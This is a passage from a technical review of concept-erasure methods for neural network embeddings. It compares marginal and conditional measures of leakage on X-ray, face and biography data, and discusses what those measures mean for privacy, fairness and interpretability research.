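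He and colleagues observed the effect on all three models. A neural network's conditional AUROC for the chest tube rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 with DINOv2 and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP. These experiments were added to the original plan, but none of the three intervals for the increase is close to zero. The harm depends on the association. For example, if women and men were equally likely to be nurses, the averages would already be equal and the method would not change the occupation coordinate.

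### Face photos where the measures nearly agree

He and colleagues also tested whether their findings generalise, using CelebA, which has 202,599 photos of 10,177 people, labelled for 40 attributes such as "Smiling" and "Wearing Lipstick". They used 85 pairs of attributes, with one as the task and the other as the concept, and four general-purpose image models. They set aside 80% of the people and did not examine that data until they had fixed their hypotheses.

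LEACE performed poorly on both the marginal and conditional measures, which were almost equal after erasure. The average conditional AUROC ranged from 0.860 to 0.900 across models, and the marginal AUROC was about 0.003 higher. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage.

The measures agree because most of the pairs are weakly associated. He and colleagues divided the pairs into thirds by the size of β, and even in the top third the average β was only 0.226. At that strength, the task label alone identifies the concept with an AUROC of about 0.61, far below what the neural network achieves from the face. The gap between the measures grew with the association, from close to zero in the bottom third to between 0.008 and 0.010 in the top third. However, removing one pair, smiling and high cheekbones, which had the largest β (0.684), cut the slope roughly in half.

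The selection of pairs may also have kept the gap small. He et al. began with 100 pairs and kept those with at least 100 images of every combination of the two attributes in each test set. When two attributes are strongly associated, some combinations tend to be rare, so this rule probably excluded some of the pairs for which the choice of measure matters most.

The verdict on these photos depended on the type of probe. A linear probe on the fitting data had an AUROC of 0.5. On new people, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, and neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. So for weakly associated attributes, an auditor learns more from replacing the linear probe with a nonlinear one than from adding the task label.

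The photos also gave weaker support to TC-LEACE. He and colleagues had predicted that it would reduce the part of the task loss that comes from comparing people who differ in the concept. On average, this part fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for twelve tests. In the top third, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of this loss. In the bottom third, it was slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes up to two directions instead of one. The test was also less reliable than planned, because only 356 of the 1,000 random resamples met the minimum group sizes. TC-LEACE's conditional leakage was slightly lower than LEACE's throughout.

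The formula for the loss from erasure did better. It predicts only the part of the loss that comes from comparing people who differ in the concept, which was most of LEACE's loss on both datasets. Applied to the original vectors before any erasure, it predicted this part for each pair of attributes with an average error of about 0.003. On the X-rays it predicted 0.146, and the actual value was 0.128, out of a total loss of 0.176. A hospital can therefore estimate most of the loss a marginal eraser would cause in its linear classifiers before using one. The formula does not apply to neural networks and greatly overestimates their loss.

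### TaCo and the occupation-only line

TaCo is one of the few erasure methods for the biographies whose developers compared it with a label-only baseline. Jourdan and colleagues split a model's vectors into 20 components, and TaCo deletes those that matter most for gender relative to occupation. They then train a small neural network to predict gender from what is left. They plot its accuracy against the loss of accuracy on occupation, with a horizontal line at 62%, the accuracy of guessing gender from occupation alone. They conclude that TaCo hides gender from neural networks better than INLP, RLACE or LEACE, with a small loss of accuracy on occupation.

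They describe the 62% line as a theoretical lower bound on gender accuracy, and consider any reduction below it pointless. This is true only if the vectors identify occupation perfectly, since an attacker can then always predict gender from occupation. They make the same point in a figure caption, where they note that lower gender accuracy implies imperfect occupation accuracy. Real vectors do not identify occupation perfectly, so the one-sided rule applies, and a method that reaches the line may still leave gender information beyond what occupation reveals.

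If the vectors did identify occupation perfectly, the label-only comparison would become conclusive in both directions, provided the auditor measured information in bits. Occupation would then add nothing to the vectors, so

$$I(E';Z)=I(W;Z)+I(E';Z\mid W)$$

and vectors that carry exactly as much information about gender as occupation does would have no conditional information. Accuracy does not have this property. Suppose that 15% of surgeons are women, and that a trace of some gendered phrase survives in the vectors of 60% of the female surgeons and 15% of the male ones. Finding the trace raises the probability that a surgeon is a woman from 15% to 41%. The best guess is still "man" for every surgeon, so accuracy does not change, although the trace separates women from men among surgeons with an AUROC of 0.725.

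Jourdan and colleagues report gender accuracy for the whole population, not within occupations, so their results don't show whether TaCo leaves such traces. Their comparison of TaCo with the other erasers is more reliable. If two erased versions of the vectors predict occupation equally well but one predicts gender more accurately, occupation is unlikely to explain the difference.

The stronger claim by Jourdan and colleagues, that no model can recover gender because TaCo deletes the information, holds only for information that was in the deleted components and nowhere else. In RoBERTa, one component that responded to biographies of professors had 33% of the total importance for occupation and 12% of the importance for gender. A method that protects occupation would keep this component. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that some components combine information about gender and occupation,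 and that deleting them would hurt performance on the occupation task.

### Seven erasers on the same nurses and surgeons

Conditional results for the biographies come from a comparison by Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*. They applied seven existing erasers to BERT vectors of nurses and surgeons from De-Arteaga and colleagues' collection, after compressing the vectors to 128 coordinates. Four of these, INLP, RLACE, LEACE and SPLINCE, are linear methods described in earlier sections. The others aim to remove nonlinear information as well:

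- LEOPARD searches for a projection that gives the vectors of women and men the same distribution.
- KRaM trains an eraser that spreads apart the vectors of people who share the same gender, while keeping the overall spread of the vectors close to its original value.
- Obliviator trains a series of networks to minimise a measure of nonlinear dependence between the vectors and gender, while preserving their dependence on the task.

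All three therefore have marginal goals. Pont and Garth score leakage as the percentage of women a probe identifies correctly plus the percentage of men it identifies correctly, minus 100. Guessing scores 0 and perfect recovery scores 100. On this scale, the label-only baseline equals β, by the same argument that gave an AUROC of ½ + |β|/2. Their test set has 4,304 female nurses, 504 female surgeons, 434 male nurses and 2,894 male surgeons. Nurses make up 89.5% of the women and 13.0% of the men, so the baseline is 76.5.

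They chose each eraser's settings so that a linear gender probe scored below 10 on the training and validation data. Every method in the table therefore passes the usual linear test. To measure conditional leakage, they trained one linear gender probe on the nurses and another on the surgeons. Within each occupation, they gave women and men equal total weight so that the probe gained nothing from guessing the more common gender.

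| | Accuracy on occupation | Gender leakage, neural network on everyone | Gender leakage, linear probe within each occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 96.8% | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| INLP | 71.7% | 93.6 | 77.6 |
| LEACE | 76.6% | 98.1 | 95.1 |
| RLACE | 76.6% | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| SPLINCE | 76.5% | 97.5 | 94.6 |
| LEOPARD | 76.6% | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| Obliviator | 75.1% | 93.4 | 86.4 |
| KRaM | 68.2% | 76.6 | 58.7 |

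The verdict changes most for LEACE. It reduces gender leakage from 98.5 to below 10 when measured by a linear probe on everyone, but only from 98.6 to 95.1 when measured by linear probes within each occupation. It also lowers occupation accuracy by 20 percentage points. *LEACE* claims that its method reduces gender bias in BERT embeddings, but the method's guarantee covers only the population as a whole.

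KRaM shows the same pattern as the X-rays. A neural network scores 76.6 on its vectors, almost exactly the label-only baseline of 76.5, so a marginal audit would find no evidence that they reveal more than occupation does. Yet linear probes score 58.7 within occupations, where occupation cannot help. KRaM's vectors also predict occupation with only 68.2% accuracy, compared with 58.2% for always guessing "nurse", which suggests that much of the 76.6 comes from something other than occupation. The neural network scores well above the label-only baseline on the other six erasers' vectors, so that comparison is enough to prove that those erasers leak.

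These figures describe the methods as Pont and Garth used them, which may not be how they work best. Pont and Garth chose the settings with the highest task accuracy among those that passed the linear test, so they did not select for how well the nonlinear erasers resisted a neural network. The table also has no results for a nonlinear probe within each occupation, which would presumably find more than the linear probes did.

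### Preparing the vectors before erasure

Pont and Garth's own method describes how strongly a representation encodes each concept and how much the concepts overlap, then trains a small neural network to change both. Used before one of the seven erasers, the network is meant to separate the task from the concept so that erasure does less damage. They measure the benefit by worst-group accuracy, the lowest task accuracy among the four combinations of task and concept. The extra step raised it by an average of 21.9 percentage points across four datasets, and linear leakage was again below 10.

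The other datasets contain photos of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, tweets labelled by dialect, and online comments labelled by whether they mention gender or sexual orientation. In these three, the test data are balanced, so the label-only baseline is zero. The table shows the results for LEACE with and without the extra step:

| | Birds | Nurses and surgeons | Tweets | Comments |
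|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy, LEACE alone | 13.7% | 59.5% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| With the extra step | 74.5% | 81.6% | 58.0% | 60.6% |
| Leakage within each task label, LEACE alone | 72.4 | 95.1 | 38.1 | 33.4 |
| With the extra step | 60.8 | 95.8 | 30.4 | 10.2 |
| Leakage to a neural network, LEACE alone | 74.6 | 98.1 | 55.1 | 36.0 |
| With the extra step | 78.6 | 98.6 | 56.5 | 37.8 |

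The extra step does better on every dataset in the first two rows. In the conditional rows, it does better on three, most clearly the comments, but shows no benefit for the nurses and surgeons. With Obliviator in place of LEACE, the extra step raised worst-group accuracy on the biographies from 58.2% to 83.5%, but also raised conditional leakage from 86.4 to 96.5, so much of the recovered accuracy came with a return of nearly all the gender signal within each occupation. The neural network's scores did not improve on any dataset. Pont and Garth report all of these figures, and caution that their main result shows better task accuracy at the same linear leakage, not complete removal of the concept.

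They also used their method to erase the concept directly, and the results show that even the linear score can mislead. On the nurses and surgeons, a linear gender probe scored 1.9, close to chance, while a linear occupation probe on the same vectors classified 92.7% of the 8,136 people correctly. Someone could use the occupation probe to guess gender by answering "woman" whenever it predicts "nurse". If the probe made no mistakes, these guesses would score 76.5. It makes about 595 mistakes, and each lowers the score by at most 100/3,328, or about 0.03 points, because the smaller group, men, has 3,328 people. The guesses therefore score at least 58.

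These vectors thus have a linear boundary that reveals gender with a score of at least 58, even though the trained gender probe scored 1.9. Both scores are possible because equal means limit a probe's average output, not which side of a threshold people fall on. The editing network probably moved the female surgeons and male nurses far enough from everyone else to equalise the averages, much as the 125 men with a score of 4 equalised them in the first section's example. A recipient who uses these vectors as intended, to identify nurses, can still guess gender from the answer, although the linear score suggests that even the gender information in occupation has gone.

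## Whether proxy signal should count: privacy, fairness and interpretation

If people can still predict occupation from vectors after gender has been erased from them, they can use occupation to guess gender. Whether this means the erasure failed depends on its purpose. The main purposes are protecting privacy, making decisions fairer, and finding out what information a model uses. There is a plausible argument for each answer, but each relies on a premise that holds for only some of these purposes.

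### The two arguments

The argument that proxy signal counts as a failure is short:

1. Erasing gender from vectors is a promise that nobody can use them to predict gender.
2. If a probe predicts gender from the vectors better than guessing, somebody can use them to predict gender, whichever features the probe relies on.
3. Therefore, any such probe shows that the eraser did not keep the promise.

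The argument that signal through occupation does not count goes as follows:

1. Occupation predicts gender because women and men are unevenly spread across occupations. This is a fact about the population, and it would be true if nobody had released any vectors.
2. The user wants the vectors to reveal occupation, and removing what occupation reveals about gender destroys the occupational signal.
3. An eraser fails only if its output reveals more about gender than the information the user wanted to keep.
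4. Therefore, guessing gender through occupation alone does not show a failure.

Both arguments are valid, and they assume different goals for erasure. Prediction works the same way whatever features the probe uses, but this matters only if erasure was meant to prevent every kind of prediction.

The claim that removal destroys occupation is slightly too strong. As the section on conflicting measures showed, an eraser can make the vectors independent of gender and keep some information about occupation, but only by treating women and men in the same occupation differently. Removing the signal through occupation therefore means either giving up occupation or leaking gender to people who know the occupation. Losing a feature also doesn't matter if nobody needs it. An application that sorts texts by tone, for example, doesn't need occupation, so its eraser can delete it.

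### Privacy: population statistics and personal records

Privacy researchers already distinguish what population statistics imply about a person from what that person's own data reveal. Differential privacy, a standard for publishing results from personal data, requires that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by at most a small factor. As He and colleagues point out, it permits inferences about a person that follow from population statistics rather than from that person's data.

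In their chest X-ray data, 39.2% of the images that show a collapsed lung also show a chest tube, compared with 1.1% of the others. Someone who knows these figures and learns that a patient had a collapsed lung can raise the estimated probability of a tube from 7.4%, the average over all images, to 39.2%. Removing one image that shows both would change the figure only from 39.21% to 39.19%, so the statistic hardly depends on any one patient's record.

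Unlike population statistics, the embedding of a patient's X-ray comes from that patient's own image. After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still use the embedding to distinguish patients with a tube from those without one, with an AUROC of 0.77. The attacker would lose this evidence about a patient if the hospital withheld that patient's embedding. So conditional information measures what the embedding discloses about the person beyond what the label-only baseline infers from population statistics.

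However, an attacker can use the statistic to learn something specific about a patient only after learning the diagnosis, which also comes from the patient's record. The argument that the association is a fact about the population therefore justifies inferring a tube from a collapsed lung, but it does not justify revealing the collapsed lung. The patient may never have agreed to release that diagnosis.

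If the patient did not agree, the objection succeeds, and the conditional measure is the wrong one. Suppose the embeddings reach an insurer with no right to know about the diagnosis or the tube. The insurer can read the diagnosis from the vectors and use it to guess the tube. Both are disclosures, so the hospital should use marginal measures of both. A better eraser for the tube would not solve the problem, because a neural network still predicts a collapsed lung with an AUROC of about 0.90 after either LEACE or TC-LEACE. Any release that is useful for diagnosis has this weakness, so the hospital has to control who receives it. He and colleagues suggest access restrictions and data-use agreements to protect against nonlinear attackers, and these would work here too.

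If the patient agreed to share the diagnosis with a research group that studies collapsed lungs, the conditional measure fits. The group is allowed to know the diagnosis, so the measure should count only what else the group learns.

A harder case is a patient who agreed to share the diagnosis without realising what it implies about past treatment. Public facts are a weak justification for this inference if the patient did not know them. The recipient may not know them either, and Jayaraman and Evans showed that a trained model can supply population patterns that an attacker lacks. The hospital can calculate the label-only baseline before it asks for consent, and can tell patients that the diagnosis alone identifies a tube with an AUROC of 0.886. If patients would then refuse, the hospital has no good reason to treat the inference as permitted.

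Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity treats all these cases the same way. As He and colleagues summarise it, whether a flow of information violates privacy depends on its context and purpose. A hospital can appropriately share a diagnosis with a research group but not with an insurer. On this view, neither the marginal nor the conditional measure is right in general, because someone first has to decide which facts each recipient may learn, and the conditional measure takes that decision as given.

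### Fairness: features that justify a difference

Women and men may be unevenly spread across occupations because of unfair treatment. In debates about fairness, the weak point is therefore the premise that occupation predicts gender because of a mere fact about the population.

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to separate acceptable from unacceptable routes by which a protected attribute, such as gender, can affect a decision. They draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects and examine every path from the attribute to the decision. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. There is unresolved discrimination if some path does not pass through a resolving variable. In these terms, the argument against counting proxy signal treats occupation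 as a resolving variable.

The main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than its male applicants, but women had applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women had a slightly higher chance of admission. A marginal measure of the decisions would show a disadvantage for women, while a measure conditional on department would not. If people accept the choice of department as non-discriminatory, the conditional measure is the right one.

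Kilbertus and colleagues relate the absence of unresolved discrimination to independence and separation, the two criteria that cannot both hold when groups differ in their true labels. It is a causal version of independence if no variable is resolving, and a causal version of separation if the true outcome is the only resolving variable.

#### The objection from unjust segregation

Conditioning on occupation can mean excusing unjust segregation. Suppose 400 of the 500 women and 400 of the 500 men in the example population applied to train as surgeons, all equally qualified. The training programme admitted all 400 men who applied but only 100 of the women, and everyone else became a nurse. This produces exactly the mix of nurses and surgeons in the example population.

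Suppose a bank lends only to surgeons, so 80% of the men and 20% of the women get a loan. Once we know a person's occupation, the bank's decision adds nothing about gender, so the conditional information is zero. But among the 800 people who applied to train as surgeons, the bank lends to all the men and a quarter of the women. If we condition on having applied instead of on occupation, the decision carries 0.44 bits of information about gender. The bank's rule passes the test conditional on occupation only because that test takes the training programme's admissions decisions as given.

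The reply is that a variable is resolving only if people accept how gender influences it, and nobody who knew about the programme would accept its influence on occupation there. The objection therefore applies to using occupation as the correlate, and conditional measures remain useful with a better correlate, such as whether somebody applied.

A second reply is that deleting occupation from the vectors would not give the rejected women their careers, and would stop a job site from matching nurses and surgeons with suitable vacancies. This is a good reason for a job site to keep occupation, but a poor one for the bank, whose loans pass on the programme's discrimination. Marginal information is therefore the better measure for the bank. A developer who cannot change the programme may still be able to remove occupation from the vectors the bank uses.

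An auditor who does not know how people came to their occupations can report both measures. The bank's decisions carry 0.278 bits of marginal information about gender and none once occupation is known. Whether those 0.278 bits are acceptable depends on whether occupation justifies the difference in decisions between genders.

#### Why data cannot settle the question

Even if everybody agrees on which variables are resolving, data alone cannot always reveal whether a decision discriminates. Kilbertus and colleagues proved this with two processes that produce exactly the same joint distribution of a protected attribute, the true outcome, two features and the best possible predictor:

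- In one process, the attribute influences the first feature, which influences the outcome. The best predictor is the first feature.
- In the other, the attribute influences the outcome, which influences the second feature. The best predictor is the second feature plus the attribute itself, and this sum equals the first feature.

If the first feature is resolving, the predictor in the first process is acceptable, but the predictor in the second is not, because it uses the attribute directly. Marginal and conditional information are the same in both processes because they depend only on the joint distribution, which the two processes share. In a related result, Dutta and colleagues showed that no observational measure has all the properties they wanted.

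Their solution requires a correct causal graph, which Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge is not always available. A vector can also satisfy their causal criterion while still carrying conditional information about the concept. In the earlier example of the training programme that admitted every woman and only the men with top scores, test scores carry 0.19 bits of information about gender conditional on admission status. But gender does not influence the scores, so a decision based on them has no unresolved discrimination.

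#### What to assume about unlisted features

A model's vectors record many features that nobody has listed, such as writing style or medical specialty. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two ways to treat these. On the sceptical view, every influence of gender on a decision is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable, meaning one that justifies the difference. On the benevolent view, an influence is a problem only if it passes through a variable that people have named as unacceptable, such as a first name. Kilbertus and colleagues call only these unacceptable variables proxies, so a resolving variable is not a proxy in their sense.

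A probe within each occupation comes close to the sceptical view, since it counts whatever occupation does not explain, including words such as "caring". The swap test fits the benevolent view, because it responds only to the named words. Choosing between the two measures therefore means deciding whether the burden of justification falls on the people who want to use a feature or on those who object to it.

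On the benevolent view, a developer has to remove the influence of the named variable but not everything associated with it. Suppose a score is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and a woman's first name in the text adds 0.5. The correction is to subtract 0.5 from the score of each text with a woman's name. If every woman has such a name, a regression of the score on the name would instead estimate an effect of 1.1, because women are also more often nurses, which accounts for the other 0.6. Kilbertus and colleagues caution against using the residual from such a regression as a "fair representation". Post-hoc orthogonalization has the same flaw.

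He and colleagues draw a similar lesson for medicine. Their analysis suggests that completely removing race or sex from medical embeddings would also suppress real group differences in how common a disease is. A model can need those differences to diagnose a patient correctly.

### Interpretation: removing a concept to see whether a model uses it

Interpretability researchers remove a concept to see how a model's behaviour changes, not to keep information from a recipient. The experiment is informative only if the edit removes that concept and nothing else. An edit that removes gender may therefore have worked perfectly even if gender can still be predicted from occupation. Treating this proxy signal as a failure encourages researchers to remove occupation as well, which spoils the experiment.

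Kumar and colleagues define a feature as derived from a concept if changing the concept in the input changes the feature. Replacing "she" with "he" in a nurse's biography does not change the person's occupation, so occupation does not derive from gender in this sense. They also proved that a classifier trained on correlated data can come to rely on the concept even when the task features alone would give perfect accuracy. High accuracy on occupation therefore does not show whether a model uses gender.

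#### Amnesic probing and its controls

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the removal test and applied it to BERT, which learns by predicting words. They used INLP to remove a grammatical property from BERT's vectors, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word.

They added two controls. In one, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions to measure how much damage any edit of that size would do. In the other, which they call the selectivity control, they gave the edited model the true value of the property and retrained the last step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. The table shows results for words the model could see in its input.

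| | Grammatical relations | Detailed parts of speech | Broad parts of speech | Phrase starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for the property | 76.0% | 89.5% | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the most common label | 11.4% | 13.2% | 31.8% | 59.3% |
| Directions removed | 738 | 585 | 264 | 36 |
| Word accuracy, original | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| After removing the property | 7.1% | 12.3% | 61.9% | 94.2% |
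| After removing random directions | 12.3% | 56.5% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| After restoring the true labels | 73.8% | 92.7% | 97.3% | 97.0% |

A probe easily detected where phrases start, but removing that information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy and the damage from removal were almost uncorrelated. This is strong evidence that a model can encode something without using it at the point tested. The evidence that a model uses a property is weaker, because removing grammatical relations deleted nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random deletions of the same size did almost as much damage.

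Elazar and colleagues recognised that the probes inside INLP can rely on features that merely correlate with the property, and urged caution about causal conclusions. The selectivity control does not fully solve this problem. In the earlier example, INLP leaves all 1,000 nurses and surgeons with the same vector, so a frozen classifier that had used only occupation falls from 1,000 correct answers to 500. If we restore everyone's true gender and retrain, the classifier can guess occupation from gender and gets 800 right. Restoring gender therefore seems to recover most of the lost accuracy, although the original classifier never used gender.

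The control still gives a warning here, because 800 is less than 1,000. But if gender and occupation agreed for 95% of people, restoring gender would bring back 950 correct answers. The control is therefore worst at detecting that a correlated feature was removed along with the concept when the two are most strongly associated, which is also when this is most likely to happen.

The restored labels can also supply information that the model never had. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing information about broad parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%. Restoring the labels raised it to 66.5%, above the original. A full recovery therefore does not prove that the edit removed only the intended property.

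#### More precise erasers, and what they still get wrong

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the test with LEACE and with mean projection, which deletes the direction between the group means. In two of three cases, random deletions damaged the main task more than INLP did, so the original method could not show that the property mattered. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE. In all three cases, restoring the true labels also recovered more of the lost performance than it did with INLP. The two newer erasers gave very similar results, and the paper recommends starting with mean projection because it needs less computation.

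This is an improvement, but both erasers still use the population-wide difference between the groups, which in the case of the nurses and surgeons includes occupation. Suppose a frozen classifier uses only the occupation coordinate, which is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons. If its probability for "nurse" is the logistic function of 10 × (coordinate − 0.5), it gives everyone's true occupation a probability of 99.3%. The classifier ignores gender, so a correct test should find that gender has no effect.

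| Eraser | Probability of the true occupation, female nurses and male surgeons | Male nurses and female surgeons | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.010 |
| LEACE | 88.1% | 99.97% | 0.147 |
| SPLINCE | 95.8% | over 99.99% | 0.050 |
| TC-LEACE | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.010 |

After LEACE, the classifier's loss is about 15 times as high, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that it uses gender. Holstege and colleagues argue that SPLINCE intervenes more precisely when the model has to stay frozen, for example by removing gender bias while preserving grammatical gender. In the classifier example, SPLINCE removes about 70% of the false effect, and TC-LEACE removes all of it because it leaves the occupation coordinate unchanged. Although He and colleagues designed TC-LEACE for releasing data, a conditional eraser also suits interventions on a frozen model.

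TC-LEACE protects only the correlate that the researcher names. A language model's vectors also encode topic, tone and much else, and any of these could correlate with gender. Without a list of correlates, testing whether the model uses gender requires another approach.

### Separating a concept from all its correlates

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, developed a measure that breaks the association between a concept and the rest of the vector. The main concept they study is whether a verb is singular or plural. They split each vector into a concept component, which lies in the directions an eraser would delete, and a remainder.

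Their toy example has two verbs, "walk" and "go", and vectors with one coordinate for the verb and one for its number. The plural "walk" makes up 30% of verbs and the singular "goes" makes up 70%, while "walks" and "go" never occur. An eraser that correctly deletes the number coordinate leaves the verb coordinate, which still determines the number. The remainder therefore carries 0.88 bits about number, which is all the information there is. Ordinary mutual information would also be 0.88 bits if the eraser had deleted the verb coordinate by mistake, and it can reach zero only if the eraser deletes both.

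Guerner and colleagues therefore calculate the information in an artificial distribution q, where the two components are independent:

$$q(h_\parallel,h_\perp)=p(h_\parallel)\,p(h_\perp)$$

Here h∥ is the concept component and h⊥ is the remainder. The procedure adds the remainder from one text to the concept component from another, and the model predicts the next word from the sum. The measure is how much information the remainder provides about whether that word is singular or plural.

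In the toy example, the remainder for "walk" gets a singular component 70% of the time and a plural one 30% of the time, so the model predicts "walks" or "walk" in those proportions. The remainder for "go" produces "goes" and "go" in the same proportions. The verb now gives no information about the number, and the measure is 0 bits. If the eraser had deleted the verb coordinate by mistake, the remainder would still determine the number and the measure would be 0.88 bits. Unlike ordinary mutual information, the measure can identify the right eraser.

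Recombining parts of vectors resembles testing on balanced data, but it needs no labels for the correlates and can produce combinations that never occur in the data. The model's response to these unfamiliar vectors may not reflect how it normally works.

#### What the measure finds in language models

Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find the concept component in GPT-2, Llama 2 and a French version of GPT-2. They scored the result on four criteria, each a ratio where 1 is ideal. Two concern the concept and two concern everything else that helps predict the next word.

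| Criterion | What the ratio measures | English verb number, GPT-2 | English verb number, Llama 2 | French adjective gender, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Concept information missing from the remainder | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Encapsulation | Concept information present in the concept component | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Containment | Other information missing from the concept component | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
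| Stability | Other information preserved in the remainder | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

With ordinary mutual information, the erasure ratios were 0.69, 0.75 and 0.49, which are lower because they also count what the correlates reveal. The gap was typically much larger for opinions in restaurant reviews, such as whether the reviewer liked the food. In one case, the ratio was 0.27 with ordinary mutual information and 0.74 with the new measure, so an auditor who counted correlates would have concluded that the eraser removed about a quarter of the information instead of about three quarters. In another case, ordinary mutual information gave the higher ratio (0.97 compared with 0.84), so it does not always exaggerate what survives.

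The ratios average 0.64 for erasure and 0.50 for encapsulation over all concepts and models, so LEACE leaves much of the concept in the remainder even by this standard. Guerner and colleagues could not determine whether LEACE's direction was contaminated by correlated features or the models encoded part of the concept nonlinearly. An eraser that optimised their measure directly might do better, but it would take too much computation to be practical.

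Guerner and colleagues also tested more directly whether the model uses the concept. They kept the remainder of one text's vector, replaced its concept component with one from a text of the opposite number, and checked whether the model now preferred "walk" to "walks". In both English models, this produced the intended verb form almost as often as the models normally choose the correct one. It failed for French gender, which they attribute to the weaker French model. Replacing a component is better evidence of use than deleting it, because damage to the vector could lower accuracy but would be unlikely to produce the intended form so often.

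### Pairs of texts that differ only in the concept

Editing the text avoids having to find the concept inside the vector. If two texts differ only in the concept, their correlates are the same, so any difference in the model's output comes from the concept. In the swap test, the average change in a biography's vector when "he" is replaced with "she" has no occupation component, while the difference between the average vectors for women and men has an occupation component of 0.6 units.

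CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews, applies this idea to opinions. People rewrote real reviews to change the opinion on one of four aspects (food, service, noise or ambience) while keeping the others the same. Researchers run a sentiment classifier on the original and the rewritten review, and the difference between the two outputs is the true effect of that aspect. They then erase the aspect from the original review's vector and check whether this changes the classifier's output in the same way.

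Guerner and colleagues used CEBaB to compare plain LEACE with their own method, which replaces the concept component. The table shows how far the predicted change in a five-star rating differed in direction from the true change, so lower values are better. It also includes the best of the other methods that CEBaB's developers tested.

| Sentiment classifier | LEACE | LEACE with replacement | Best other method |
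|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

Replacement helped considerably in BERT and RoBERTa and slightly outperformed the best other method. In GPT-2, neither version of LEACE predicted the direction of the change. An eraser can therefore satisfy linear guardedness perfectly and still poorly predict how changing the concept would affect the model's output.

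What the pairs can show depends on the edits. Swapping pronouns can show that a model ignores pronouns but not that it ignores gender in every form. Rewriting a whole review is more thorough, but people have to do it, and they may change more than they intend.

Suitable pairs are much harder to make for images. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width, and that two images rarely match in all other respects. It therefore builds approximate pairs by matching the vectors of two groups one to one to minimize the total distance between partners. This assumes that nearby vectors are similar in everything except the concept.

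Correlates can undermine this matching. If we matched the 500 women with the 500 men in the example population, at most 100 pairs could consist of two nurses and at most 100 of two surgeons. At least 300 pairs would contain a female nurse and a male surgeon, so the partners in most pairs would differ in occupation as well as gender. The paper matches images only within a fixed part of its data. Similarly, we could match people only within each occupation, which would prevent the mixed pairs but leave 300 women and 300 men without partners.

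### Where the purposes need different measures

Interpretability researchers ask what would happen if the gender in a text changed but the occupation stayed the same. For fairness, we may need to ask what would have happened if the person had been a man. A woman whom the surgical programme rejected might then have been a surgeon. Occupation can therefore carry the effect of gender in a person's life even when it does not carry any effect of gender in the text.

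The table applies the measures to three kinds of vectors from earlier sections. The first records only occupation. The second is the mismatch marker, which is 1 for female surgeons and male nurses and 0 for everyone else. The third records only test scores, where the correlate is admission to the programme that took every woman and only the men with top scores. Each entry shows whether the signal is a problem.

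| | Privacy, recipient may know the correlate | Privacy, recipient may see only the vectors | Fairness, correlate justifies a difference | Fairness, correlate does not justify it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable measure | Conditional information | Marginal information | Paths from gender that avoid the correlate | All paths from gender | Effect of changing only the gender |
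| Occupation | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mismatch marker | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test scores | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The test scores are a problem only for privacy, and only if the recipient has the admission list. The two privacy columns differ on every row, so a hospital that does not know what its recipients may learn cannot choose between the measures. If the vectors will reach both kinds of recipient, they have to pass both tests. Vectors that still reveal occupation cannot pass both when occupation and gender are associated, so the hospital would need to prepare separate releases or restrict who receives the data.
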